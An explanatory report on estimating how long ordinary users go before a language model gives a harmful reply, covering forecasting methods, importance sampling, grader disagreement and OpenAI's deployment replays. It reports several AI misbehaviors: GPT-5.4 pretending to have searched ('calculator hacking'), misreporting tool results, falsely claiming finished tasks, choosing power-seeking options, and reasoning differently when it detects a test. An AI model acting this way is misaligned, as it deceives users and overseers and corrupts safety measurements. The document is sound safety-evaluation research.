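In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to extrapolate from a test to failures that the test did not reveal. A query has some probability of producing a bad answer, which they call its elicitation probability, even if every answer so far has been good. For one fixed harmful sentence, they can calculate this probability directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word, so they can measure extremely small risks without waiting for the model to write the sentence.

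Most of the danger often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger sample of queries is likely to contain a worse one. To forecast how much worse, the researchers convert each probability *p* to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*).

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums, suggests that at the top of many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least ψ falls along a straight line. The researchers fit the line to the 10 highest scores in the test:

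ln(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*,

where one query in *n* scores at least ψ. They then extend the line to larger values of *n*.

Suppose, for example, that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10<sup>−6</sup>, and one in 1,000 has at least 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. In a straight-line extrapolation, it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows by a factor of 10. The worst query in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%, both much higher than that of any query in the test.

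The researchers also forecast the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one bad answer when each of *n* queries gets one answer:

*R*(*n*) = 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *p<sub>n</sub>*).

If *R*(*n*) is the probability of at least one harmful output in *n* queries, and time is measured in queries from the whole user base, then 1 − *R*(*n*) is the survival curve for time to first harmful output. The median time is the *n* at which *R*(*n*) reaches 50%. *R*(*n*) can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce a harmful output. With 100,000 queries that each have a one-in-100,000 chance, it is about 63%.

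In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results for 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that an underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate may cause a false alarm or waste auditors' effort.

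Forecasts for the worst query had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for the simpler method. For aggregate risk, forecasts from 1,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. An evaluator could use such a forecast to tell a failure expected within days from one expected after many years, but not to choose between two models whose risks differ by a factor of three. The forecasts also depend on only 10 queries, so a different test sample can change them.

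The queries in this experiment were attempts to obtain dangerous instructions, so the forecasts concern adversarial failures. A second experiment was closer to ordinary use. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave the model multiple-choice questions that included a bad option, such as seeking power. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose the bad option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to artificial multiple-choice questions may not reflect behavior in open-ended use.

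They also suggest applying the method after release. A developer could track the highest elicitation probabilities in live traffic to forecast how much longer a model can run at low risk. This would be a running estimate of the time to first failure, updated as people's use changes.

### What importance sampling buys

Another approach is to test where failures are common and then correct for having done so. This is called importance sampling. If a request *x* makes up a share *u*(*x*) of ordinary use and a share *v*(*x*) of the test, each failure on it counts with weight *u*(*x*)/*v*(*x*). The estimated rate from *k* test turns is

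*r̂* = (1/*k*) Σ [*u*(*x<sub>i</sub>*)/*v*(*x<sub>i</sub>*)] *Y<sub>i</sub>*,

where *Y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one request in 10,000 is sensitive, and the model fails on 10% of those and never on anything else. The true failure rate is one in 100,000, so a random sample of 1,000 turns would almost certainly contain no failure. If a tester instead makes half of the 1,000 turns sensitive, about 50 will fail. Sensitive requests are 5,000 times as common in the test as in use, so each failure counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. Fifty failures add up to 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 turns gives the correct rate of one in 100,000. Random sampling would need about 5.5 million turns to estimate the rate as precisely.

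The same correction can turn a red-teaming result into a frequency. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that any red-teaming method works if the tester can calculate the weights. Testers usually can't, because they don't know how often a red team's prompts occur in ordinary use.

Wu and Hilton tested the idea in a setting where they could check the estimates. They estimated how often three very small language models would produce a particular word or word fragment on eight artificial kinds of input. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, and these were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to be useful. Two forms of importance sampling gave the best estimates.

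Their other approach fits a statistical distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and calculates how much of that distribution would lead to the rare output, so it doesn't need to find a single failure. In the better version, the researchers split the activity from each run into two uncorrelated parts and recombined parts from different runs, which turned 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than random sampling. It could be useful for failures that no search can find, although the experiments covered only single-word outputs and inputs made of independently chosen pieces.

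*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to whole answers. The method keeps the question fixed, draws answers from an altered version of the model that produces harmful ones more often, and weights each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than random sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

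They also showed why a single answer per request is weak evidence. On 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% when the researchers took only the model's most likely answer. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. The share for Olmo-3-7B rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

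Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safeguards, and some rephrasings changed the risk of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the estimated risk for the model Phi-4 rose from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A time measured by repeating one prompt may therefore be a poor estimate for someone who words the same request differently.

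The savings grow as failures become rarer. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%, with a standard error of about 1% of the rate. Random sampling would need about 100 million trials to measure a 0.01% rate that precisely. The paper measured mistakes on a benchmark rather than harmful outputs, but the statistics are the same.

Choosing where to sample still requires some knowledge of the failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that an event with probability μ appears on average once in 1/μ ordinary runs, so training a model to distinguish runs with the event from runs without it is also a difficult rare-event problem. If testers sample answers from an altered model that seldom produces one kind of failure, the estimate will usually be too low, and testers won't be able to tell from the sample. Angell and colleagues'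 method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have.

### When the test does not resemble real use

All these estimates depend on how well the test queries represent real ones. In the invented example above, suppose people send sensitive requests 10 times as often as the tester assumed. The true failure rate is then 10 times the estimate, and a larger sample only makes the tester more confident in the wrong figure.

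In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generated artificial prompts from the vocabularies of different language models and estimated how often a model would write more than 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) or get stuck repeating itself. One Nvidia model passed the length limit on 54.5% of prompts from one source and 0.93% from another. Across the models tested, changing the source changed the estimates by up to a factor of 100, and neither source consistently produced more failures. The researchers state that their figures are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often these failures occur in use.

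Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when real queries differ from test queries. They hope that past queries or a small trial will be representative for many risks, but acknowledge that people may use a more capable model in new ways. Williams and colleagues sampled real conversations, which removes much of the guesswork, and suggest adding importance sampling to find rarer failures. But they say neither technique would be enough if a new model's abilities led to failures that did not appear in conversations with older models.

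## Who counts as an ordinary user, and what counts as harm

Measuring the time to first harmful output requires deciding which users are ordinary and which replies are harmful. Collecting more conversations doesn't settle either question. Two evaluators could read the same million conversations and report very different times if only one of them treats a teenager's second try at a refused question as an attack, or if one uses a stricter grader.

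### Kinds of user

Microsoft's red team classifies the users it imitates as adversarial or benign, based on their intent. If both get the same harmful content, Bullwinkel and colleagues consider the benign user's case "probably worse" and note that most safety research overlooks it. One likely reason it is worse is that an attacker expects the content, while a benign user may be unprepared for it or act on it.

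In *STAR* (2024), a Google DeepMind study, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues also define red teaming as adversarial. Someone who gets a harmful output by accident is therefore not red teaming, even if a tester would have typed the same words. But intent comes in degrees, and the researchers told their 225 red teamers to attack at a low, medium or high level of adversariality. A low-level attack may look much like an ordinary conversation.

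"Ordinary" can therefore blur several kinds of people:

| User | What the person wants | Tries to defeat safeguards? | A harmful reply counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with a routine task | Help with the task | No | Incidental |
| Curious person | To learn about a subject, perhaps a dangerous one | No | Incidental |
| Person in crisis | Relief, comfort or a means of self-harm | Rarely | Disputed |
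| Child | Anything from homework help to personal advice | Sometimes | Usually incidental, under a stricter standard |
| Casual tester | To see what the system will do | Yes, briefly | Adversarial, with little effort |
| Determined attacker | The harmful output itself | Yes, persistently | Adversarial |

Casual testers may mean no harm. Most of the people interviewed for *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), a study of why and how people attack language models, did it for fun, and many were curious. But even a few casual testers can distort a rate for ordinary users. If one turn in 1,000 came from someone testing limits and 1% of those turns produced a failure, these testers would add one failure per 100,000 turns, more than a quarter of the self-harm rate that OpenAI's researchers estimated for GPT-5.4.

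The industry consortium MLCommons has tried to build types of user into a safety benchmark. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes a trial version with three types: a typical adult, an adult who intends to harm others, and an adult at risk of self-harm. The last two ask basic questions and use no advanced techniques. The typical adult does not want to provoke an unsafe reply but may ask about something that leads to one.

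The full release of *AILuminate* (2025) does not include the typical adult as a user type. It has 12,000 prompts in its official test set and two types of user, "naive" and "knowledgeable". Both are malicious or vulnerable people seeking hazardous replies. The knowledgeable users also understand a little about how safety measures work, but neither type represents an expert attacker. Contractors wrote the prompts for particular hazards, and each test consists of one prompt and one reply. The benchmark is closer to everyday misuse than expert red teaming is, but a good grade is weak evidence of how safe a system is for someone who asks for a recipe or a budget.

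Red teamers spend little time on advice and recommendations, where many real users run into trouble. Weidinger and colleagues took about 3,200 conversations that users had flagged for undesired behavior, added conversations from three red-teaming efforts, and grouped them all by subject. About 30% of the flagged conversations fell into a group concerned with advice and recommendations, compared with less than 1.5% of the conversations in each red-teaming set. These percentages are not rates of harm, because users flag unhelpful replies as well as harmful ones.

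### Three hard cases

When a person in distress sincerely asks for a way to hurt themselves and gets an answer, it makes more sense to count the failure as incidental, even though a literal reading would exclude it because the person wanted the dangerous information. They did nothing to defeat the system, and the safety standard exists largely to protect people in their position. The same reasoning does not extend to someone who plainly asks for help in attacking another person, because there the standard protects somebody else from the user.

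Institutions differ in how they classify distressed users. Bullwinkel and colleagues list them among people with no adversarial intent, and their team has tested chatbots by playing someone who is grieving or considering self-harm. *AILuminate* puts vulnerable and malicious users in the same two categories. An evaluator testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests can reasonably combine the two groups, since the right reply may be a refusal in both cases, but one measuring how long vulnerable people can safely use a product has to separate them.

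The choice has a large effect on the self-harm figures. Williams and colleagues define that category as unsafe assistance, which suggests that many of the failures began with a user asking for that assistance, so excluding everyone who asked could remove most of the events. People in crisis can also receive harmful replies they did not request. GPT-5.4 encouraged unhealthy emotional dependence in 32.1 of every 100,000 turns, nearly nine times its self-harm rate. It reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 of every 100,000.

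A teenager might ask about a drug, get a refusal, reword the question once and receive a dangerous answer. Models sometimes refuse harmless questions, so rewording is a normal way to correct a misunderstanding. The failure is incidental if the teenager was honestly trying to be clearer, but adversarial if the teenager disguised the purpose of the question, even though this took very little skill. A strict evaluator could object that the teenager already knew the limit from the refusal. A more lenient one could reply that a safeguard that fails at the first rewording offers ordinary teenagers little protection, whatever their motives. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rephrasing can change the risk by several orders of magnitude, which supports the lenient view.

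A user's age matters for deciding what counts as harm, as well as for judging intent. *AILuminate* treats sexual content as a contextual hazard, which means testers can exclude it for some products, but it is unacceptable in a product aimed at children. The same reply could therefore count as the first harmful output for a 13-year-old but not for an adult.

The last case is a user who presses "regenerate" ten times, which gives the model ten more chances to fail. If the user just wants a funnier joke, a harmful one is incidental, but someone who regenerates a refusal until the model complies is trying to get the harmful output, even without typing a new prompt. Product logs can often distinguish these cases because they record whether the earlier replies were refusals.

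Logs are less helpful with the other cases. "Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons" calls "typical", "vulnerable" and "malicious" contested concepts, and notes that few people are only vulnerable or only malicious and that prompts alone do not always reveal a user's intent. A developer can reduce this problem by publishing a rule based on observable behavior, such as "exclude failures that follow two or more attempts to reverse a refusal", and reporting the result with and without the excluded cases. If the two results are close, disagreement about intent makes little difference to that model's result.

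### The same answer can be safe for one person and dangerous for another

The MLCommons paper distinguishes a harm, a loss or damage that people suffer, from a hazard, something with the potential to cause it. Graders who read transcripts can usually see only the hazard, because they don't know whether the user followed the advice. The safety standard they apply may therefore be a crude guide to what happens afterward.

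*AILuminate* uses a crude test of harm for specialized advice. A reply about medicine, law, money or voting passes only if it includes a disclaimer or refuses to advise. Graders are told to ignore whether the advice is correct, so a wrong dose with a disclaimer would pass. The rule is easy to apply consistently, but a time to first harmful output based on it would partly measure how soon a model leaves out a disclaimer, even when its advice is correct.

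*Safe for Whom?*, a 2026 conference paper by Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, tested how much a grade depends on knowing the user. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about health and personal finance based on Reddit posts, with six questions on each of four themes in both fields. None of the questions included personal details.

For each theme, people with professional experience in health care or financial advice invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. The researchers kept three profiles at each level. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. The grader, OpenAI's o3 model, scored the answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once when given a client's profile.

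Without a profile, average scores were around 5 ("safe"). With the profile of a highly vulnerable client, they fell to around 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for all three models in both fields. For clients with low vulnerability, they rose slightly. A sensible-looking plan in the paper for getting in shape before a big event, for example, includes eating less. It suits a healthy 27-year-old runner but could endanger a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

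If a score of 3 or lower counts as a harmful output, many highly vulnerable users would receive one in the first reply, while a grader without their profiles would record none. But the model did not have the profiles either, and a developer could fairly object that it cannot tailor advice to facts it was not given. The answer depends on whether the metric is meant to measure how well the model used the information it had, which a grader can judge from the conversation alone, or the risk to the user, for which the grader also needs the profile.

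In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five personal facts to each question. They chose the facts using either professionals' rankings of what mattered most for safety or regular chatbot users' rankings of what they would be likely to mention. The two rankings largely agreed, and the choice between them made no significant difference. With more facts, scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4, but they stayed about a point below the scores that the grader gave without a profile.

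The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers did not check o3's scores against human experts' scores. The profiles are also not a representative sample of users. But the gap ran in the same direction across models and subjects, which fits the earlier point that the time for an average user can hide a much shorter time for people at high risk.

Some harms appear only across many replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe asking an image generator 50 times for a picture of people such as a secretary and a boss, without mentioning gender, to see whom it drew in each role. Fifty male bosses in a row would be a stereotype, even though any one of the pictures would be unremarkable, so there is no particular turn at which the first harmful output occurs.

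### Graders disagree most about the rare cases

Graders given the same replies and the same information still reach different verdicts. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five had developed their own definition of harmfulness. Twenty-three gave no definition, and many of the others took one from earlier work or left the decision to their automated grader.

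The researchers ran eight of these graders on 1,040 replies that two older Llama models had given under an automated attack. On the same 520 Llama-3 replies, one grader counted 1.9% of the attacks as successful and another counted 7.7%. At those rates, the first success would take an average of 53 attempts according to the first grader and 13 according to the second. The first grader rated Llama-3 safer than Llama-2, while the second rated it less safe. The first author's labels showed little difference between the two models.

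The graders agreed unanimously on 928 of the 1,040 replies, and they judged almost all of those 928 harmless. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that the human annotator labeled harmful. Graders can therefore agree on most replies and still disagree about most of the ones that determine the time to first harmful output. The human labels came from one person, and another annotator might have chosen differently.

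Wan and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to some graders checking whether the model complied with a harmful request, while others check whether the reply could plausibly cause harm. In one case, a model asked for fake news wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding someone's underwear. Two graders flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as parody. Ordinary users often make no harmful request, so compliance is a poor standard for incidental failures. The simplest grader in the study counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so on ordinary traffic it would wrongly flag almost every helpful answer.

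Human graders also disagree, and not always because they are careless. Weidinger and colleagues had people judge conversations in which red teamers had tried to draw out hate speech or stereotypes about particular groups. Graders who belonged to the targeted group found a violation in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for other graders. The gap was larger for hate speech (50% against 41%), while the gap for stereotypes could have been due to chance. Across all the policies in the study, agreement on whether a reply broke the rules was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

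Some graders excused the model because they thought the attacker had tricked it. They let their judgment of the user's behavior affect their judgment of the reply, but measuring time to first harmful output requires making the two separately. An evaluator can keep them separate by having one group label the reply and another classify the user's behavior, then combining the labels.

### How false alarms shorten the time

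Suppose everyone agrees on the standard, and a model's true failure rate on self-harm is 3.7 per 100,000 turns. The grader catches every failure but wrongly flags 0.1% of safe replies. In 100,000 turns, it flags about 100 safe replies and 3.7 real failures, so fewer than 4% of its flags are correct. The average time to the first flag is about 960 turns (100,000/103.7), while the average time to the first real failure is about 27,000 turns.

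| | True failures | Grader's flags |
|---|---|---|
| Events per 100,000 turns | 3.7 | 103.7 |
| Average time to the first | 27,000 turns | 960 turns |
| Users without one after 300 turns | 98.9% | 73% |
| Average time if the model's true failure rate halves | 54,000 turns | 980 turns |

The last row may trouble developers most, because halving the real failure rate lengthens the time to the first flag by only 2%, which would be easy to miss. A small change in the grader would affect that time much more.

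The 0.1% false-alarm rate is an assumption, and the rate for OpenAI's grader must be far lower in this category, because the grader flagged only 3.7 self-harm failures per 100,000 turns in total. Williams and colleagues note that their rates come from graders that they validated but that may be imperfect. The true failure rate could be below 3.7 per 100,000 if some flags were wrong, or higher if the grader missed failures.

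Other graders produce many more false alarms. *AILuminate* uses a grader designed to miss as few violations as possible, and reports that it probably overcounts unsafe replies. The benchmark gives its top grade to systems with at most 0.1% unsafe replies, so a grader with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would put a model with no unsafe replies right at that limit. For its lower grades, *AILuminate* compares each system with reference models scored by the same grader, which offsets much of the bias. Time to first harmful output, measured in turns, does not include such a comparison.

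### Why a first-event measure suffers more than a rate

Analysts can correct a rate for known grading errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that medical statisticians developed for imperfect diagnostic tests. If *f* is the share of replies flagged, *a* is the false-alarm rate among safe replies, and *c* is the share of real failures that the grader catches, the estimated true rate is

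*r̂* = (*f* − *a*)/(*c* − *a*).

In the example, *f* is 0.001037, *a* is 0.001 and *c* is 1, which gives the correct rate of 3.7 per 100,000. The formula needs only totals, so it works even if nobody knows which flags were false.

A first-event measure stops at the first flag, and that flag is usually false. If we followed 1,000 users for 10,000 turns each, about 309 would have a real failure, but the first flag would be real for only about 36 of them. For most of the others, a false alarm would end the record before the real failure occurred. Stopping at the first flag would also discard about 90% of the turns, which an analyst could have used to estimate a rate.

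Baum, Kulathinal and Auranen (2021), in *Mitigation of biases in estimating hazard ratios*, describe the same problem in studies of flu vaccines, where researchers stop following a patient at the first recorded infection. If *S*(*t*) is the true survival curve and false alarms arrive at a constant rate *a*, the observed curve is

*S*<sub>obs</sub>(*t*) = [1 − *c*(1 − *S*(*t*))] × e<sup>−*at*</sup>.

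The part in square brackets is the chance that no real event has been caught by time *t*, and the last part is the chance that there has been no false alarm. To correct for false alarms, Baum and colleagues randomly delete recorded events, keeping each with the estimated probability that it is real, then repeat this several times and combine the results. In the chatbot example, this would keep about one flag in 28. The method can recover a result for the whole group, but it cannot show when any particular user first had a real failure.

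Missed failures instead make the measured time too long. Ackerman, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement error and bias in real-world oncology endpoints*, simulated cancer patients whose disease worsened, or who died, after a median of 34.2 months. When records missed half of the cases of worsening, the measured median was 13 months too long. When 20% of the patients without such an event received a false diagnosis of one, the median was 6.4 months too short. They note that only real events can be missed, so when real events are rare, false positives are more likely to drive the error. A grader that missed half of the failures in the chatbot example would still raise its first flag after about 980 turns.

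Correcting a rate has limits too, because the false-alarm rate must be known very accurately when failures are rare. If the evaluator in the example estimated *a* at 0.11% instead of 0.10%, the corrected failure rate would be negative. With an estimate of 0.09%, it would be nearly four times too high. To estimate *a* with a standard error of 0.001 percentage points, people would have to check about 10 million safe replies. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) shows how the correction fails with little data. For one film catalog, the false-alarm rate was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

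### What human review can repair

Checking the flags takes much less work than checking safe replies. In the example, 1,000 flags would come from about 960,000 turns, and reviewers would find about 36 real failures among the flags. Multiplying the share of real flags by the overall flag rate gives 3.7 failures per 100,000 turns, with a standard error of about 0.6. If the reviewers are right, a thousand human judgments of flags give a more precise estimate than 10 million judgments of safe replies.

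Correcting the time to first harmful output for each user takes more work. Reviewers have to go through the user's flags in order, dismissing false ones, until they find a real failure or the record ends. On average they would read 28 flags to find one real failure. They can do this for a sample of users, but a random sample of flags wouldn't work, because a skipped flag could be a user's first real failure.

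Reviewers also need to judge replies independently of the automated grader. In the study of recommendation systems, the labeling form displayed the grader's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this biases people's labels toward it. An evaluator can hide the verdict and mix unflagged replies with the flagged ones, so that reviewers do not assume every reply is suspicious.

Reviewing flagged outputs does not find the failures that the grader missed. If the grader catches only half of all failures, even perfect reviewers will report a rate of 1.85 per 100,000 instead of 3.7, and users will appear to go twice as long without a failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated agents that handle transactions, found that one grader recognized only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. In one case it flagged nothing. The paper concludes that a rate near zero from such a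 grader gives no information about the true rate.

If the grader misses 1.85 failures per 100,000 turns, reviewers would need to read about 160,000 unflagged replies to have a 95% chance of finding one that it missed. Evaluators can instead test the grader on failures that people have already identified, but it may do worse on unfamiliar kinds. And reviewers who see only the transcript would probably approve the fitness plan for the 17-year-old, because nothing in the conversation mentions the anorexia.

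## How to sample realistic use

To estimate how long ordinary users go without a harmful output, evaluators need examples of ordinary use to grade. These can come from production traffic (people's conversations with a released product), public logs of chats that volunteers agreed to share, sessions with recruited participants, or language models simulating users. The table compares these sources for testing a model before its release.

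| Source | Who is included | What is missing | Who can use it | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production traffic | Users of the current product who allow this use of their data | People who opt out, private modes, reactions to the new model | The developer | Rate per turn |
| Public chat logs | Volunteers who let researchers publish their chats | Recent habits, private subjects, most agent work | Anyone | Rate per turn |
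| Recruited participants | People who sign up for a study | Purposes of their own, months of use, most people in crisis | Anyone with a budget and access to the model | Rate, and time over a short period |
| Simulated users | Characters described in a prompt | Real people's impatience, vagueness and mistakes | Anyone with access to the model | Rate and time, for simulated users only |

Real conversations show what people ask for, but an older model wrote the replies. Recruited participants and simulated users can talk to the new model from the first message, but they usually follow someone else's instructions.

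### Replaying production traffic

Deployment simulation, which OpenAI published in June 2026, has five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated search of the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
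4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the graders' instructions, and calculate how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked the 11 kinds of disallowed content and nine other categories of misbehavior, mostly kinds of dishonesty or poor conduct, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. A model graded only the last reply in each conversation.

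For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release. None of them looked at the results from real use until the next day, so they could not have adjusted the forecasts to fit. But a company deciding whether to release the model would have had only the March forecasts. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

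### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000 turns, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. With a constant risk per turn, the forecast time to the first failure would be off by the same factor, so a forecast of six months could mean four months or nine. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that most users would see within weeks from one that most would not see for years.

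The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. If every user had the same risk and took 10 turns a day, the median time to a user's first case would be about 11 years at the predicted rate and about six and a half months at the real rate.

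Williams and colleagues also compared their forecasts with a baseline forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Deployment simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but no better overall, and the difference was well within what chance could produce. It tended to do better where rates had changed a lot. Its forecast was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9.

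This pattern is of limited help to a developer, who knows before release which rates the simulation predicts will change but not which ones actually will. The simulation correctly predicted a large rise in misstatements about the results of using tools, from 65 per 100,000 to 198, and the new rate was 207. But it also predicted that the rate of calculator hacking would fall to about a sixth of its old level of 11 per 100,000, and that rate tripled.

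The researchers ran further replays to trace the errors to two sources. First, they had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. The model and messages were the same as in real use, so any difference in the failure rate came from the test environment. They then compared this replay with one in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from GPT-5.2's conversations, which showed the effect of changes in how people used ChatGPT. The two errors multiply, so they can cancel out. If one halved the predicted failure rate and the other doubled it, the forecast would be right by luck.

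Most of the largest errors came from the test environment. With a perfect copy of the real product, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the test replies with different software from the real product's. They have since corrected this. This is encouraging, because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask. They caution that a model with very different abilities might change people's habits more than these four models did.

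Agents are harder to replay, because a model that can edit files or send messages might do real damage during the test. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model was then given a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to identify the real one. It chose wrongly in 11.6% of cases when the simulator lacked the extra information and in 49.5% when the simulator had all of it, which is about the error rate expected from guessing.

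### Why it matters whether a model can recognize a test

Replayed conversations look more like real use than conventional tests do. In the test-recognition experiment described earlier, GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from people casually trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

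Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model fails 10 times per 100,000 turns in conversations it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. In real use, it would fail 9.46 times per 100,000 turns, because it would classify 5.38% of conversations as tests. A replay would give nearly the same rate, 9.49. A test that the model classified correctly 99% of the time would give a rate of 0.1, and the estimated time to the first failure would be almost 100 times too long.

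No one has shown that GPT-5.2 behaves this way, but its reasoning also differed between tests and real use. A monitoring program found reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader might want, in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of replayed ones. Across conventional tests, the figure ranged from 0.84% to 76%. Because these replays used GPT-5.2's own past conversations, they do not show whether a new model would detect that a different model had written the earlier replies.

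### Why a replay gives a rate and not a time

Suppose someone sent 40 messages to GPT-5.2 in one conversation, and the sample includes the 12th. Replaying that message with GPT-5.4 shows how it would answer after 11 replies from GPT-5.2. It does not show whether GPT-5.4 would have given a harmful reply earlier, or what the person would have written after seeing its answer. An evaluator would need to know both to find the turn at which GPT-5.4 would first give this person a harmful output.

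Averaging over many replays gives a rate of harmful outputs per turn, but the same rate can correspond to very different times to first harmful output, depending on how the risk is spread across users.

A developer could get closer by replaying every message in one person's history, in order. This would give a provisional time to first harmful output, although each new reply would still follow the old model's replies. The developer would also need to keep each person's conversations linked, which OpenAI's removal of identifiers prevents. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates. But they were estimating rates, so later turns could still matter for an individual's time to first harmful output.

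After release, a developer could grade each consenting user's real conversations in order, without replaying anything, and publish only the survival curve. The privacy risk would be greater than with a random sample of turns, because the graders would process long personal histories. A published figure for a very small group could also reveal something about its members.

Privacy rules also limit who appears in the sample. The study left out people who had not agreed to the use of their data, and it excluded temporary chats, which are not saved in the user's history. People may use temporary chats for private subjects, such as their mental health, so the sample may miss some of the most dangerous conversations. If the excluded conversations made up 10% of turns and had 10 times the self-harm rate of the rest, the true overall rate would be 7.0 per 100,000 instead of 3.7.

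The study left out traffic from business accounts, OpenAI employees, the Codex coding tool and outside companies' software. It also left out conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. It covered only "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. Even within the sample, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

### Public chat logs

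Outside researchers cannot use OpenAI's logs, but they can replay public ones. The largest test of this approach used WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their chats with identifying details removed. For the test, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models and compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT traffic.

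Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT traffic. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure, they were right 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, but not accurate enough for a close decision between two models.

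*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. The average error was roughly threefold, and 95% of forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The method failed badly for six categories that the researchers associate with agents, such as promising to work in the background or misreporting tool results, where errors were on average about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few rates near zero can inflate this kind of average, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

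WildChat contains little of the long, tool-based work that people now give to models. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. The collection therefore contains little information about failures that appear only after many turns. People who agreed to publish their chats may also have avoided sensitive subjects.

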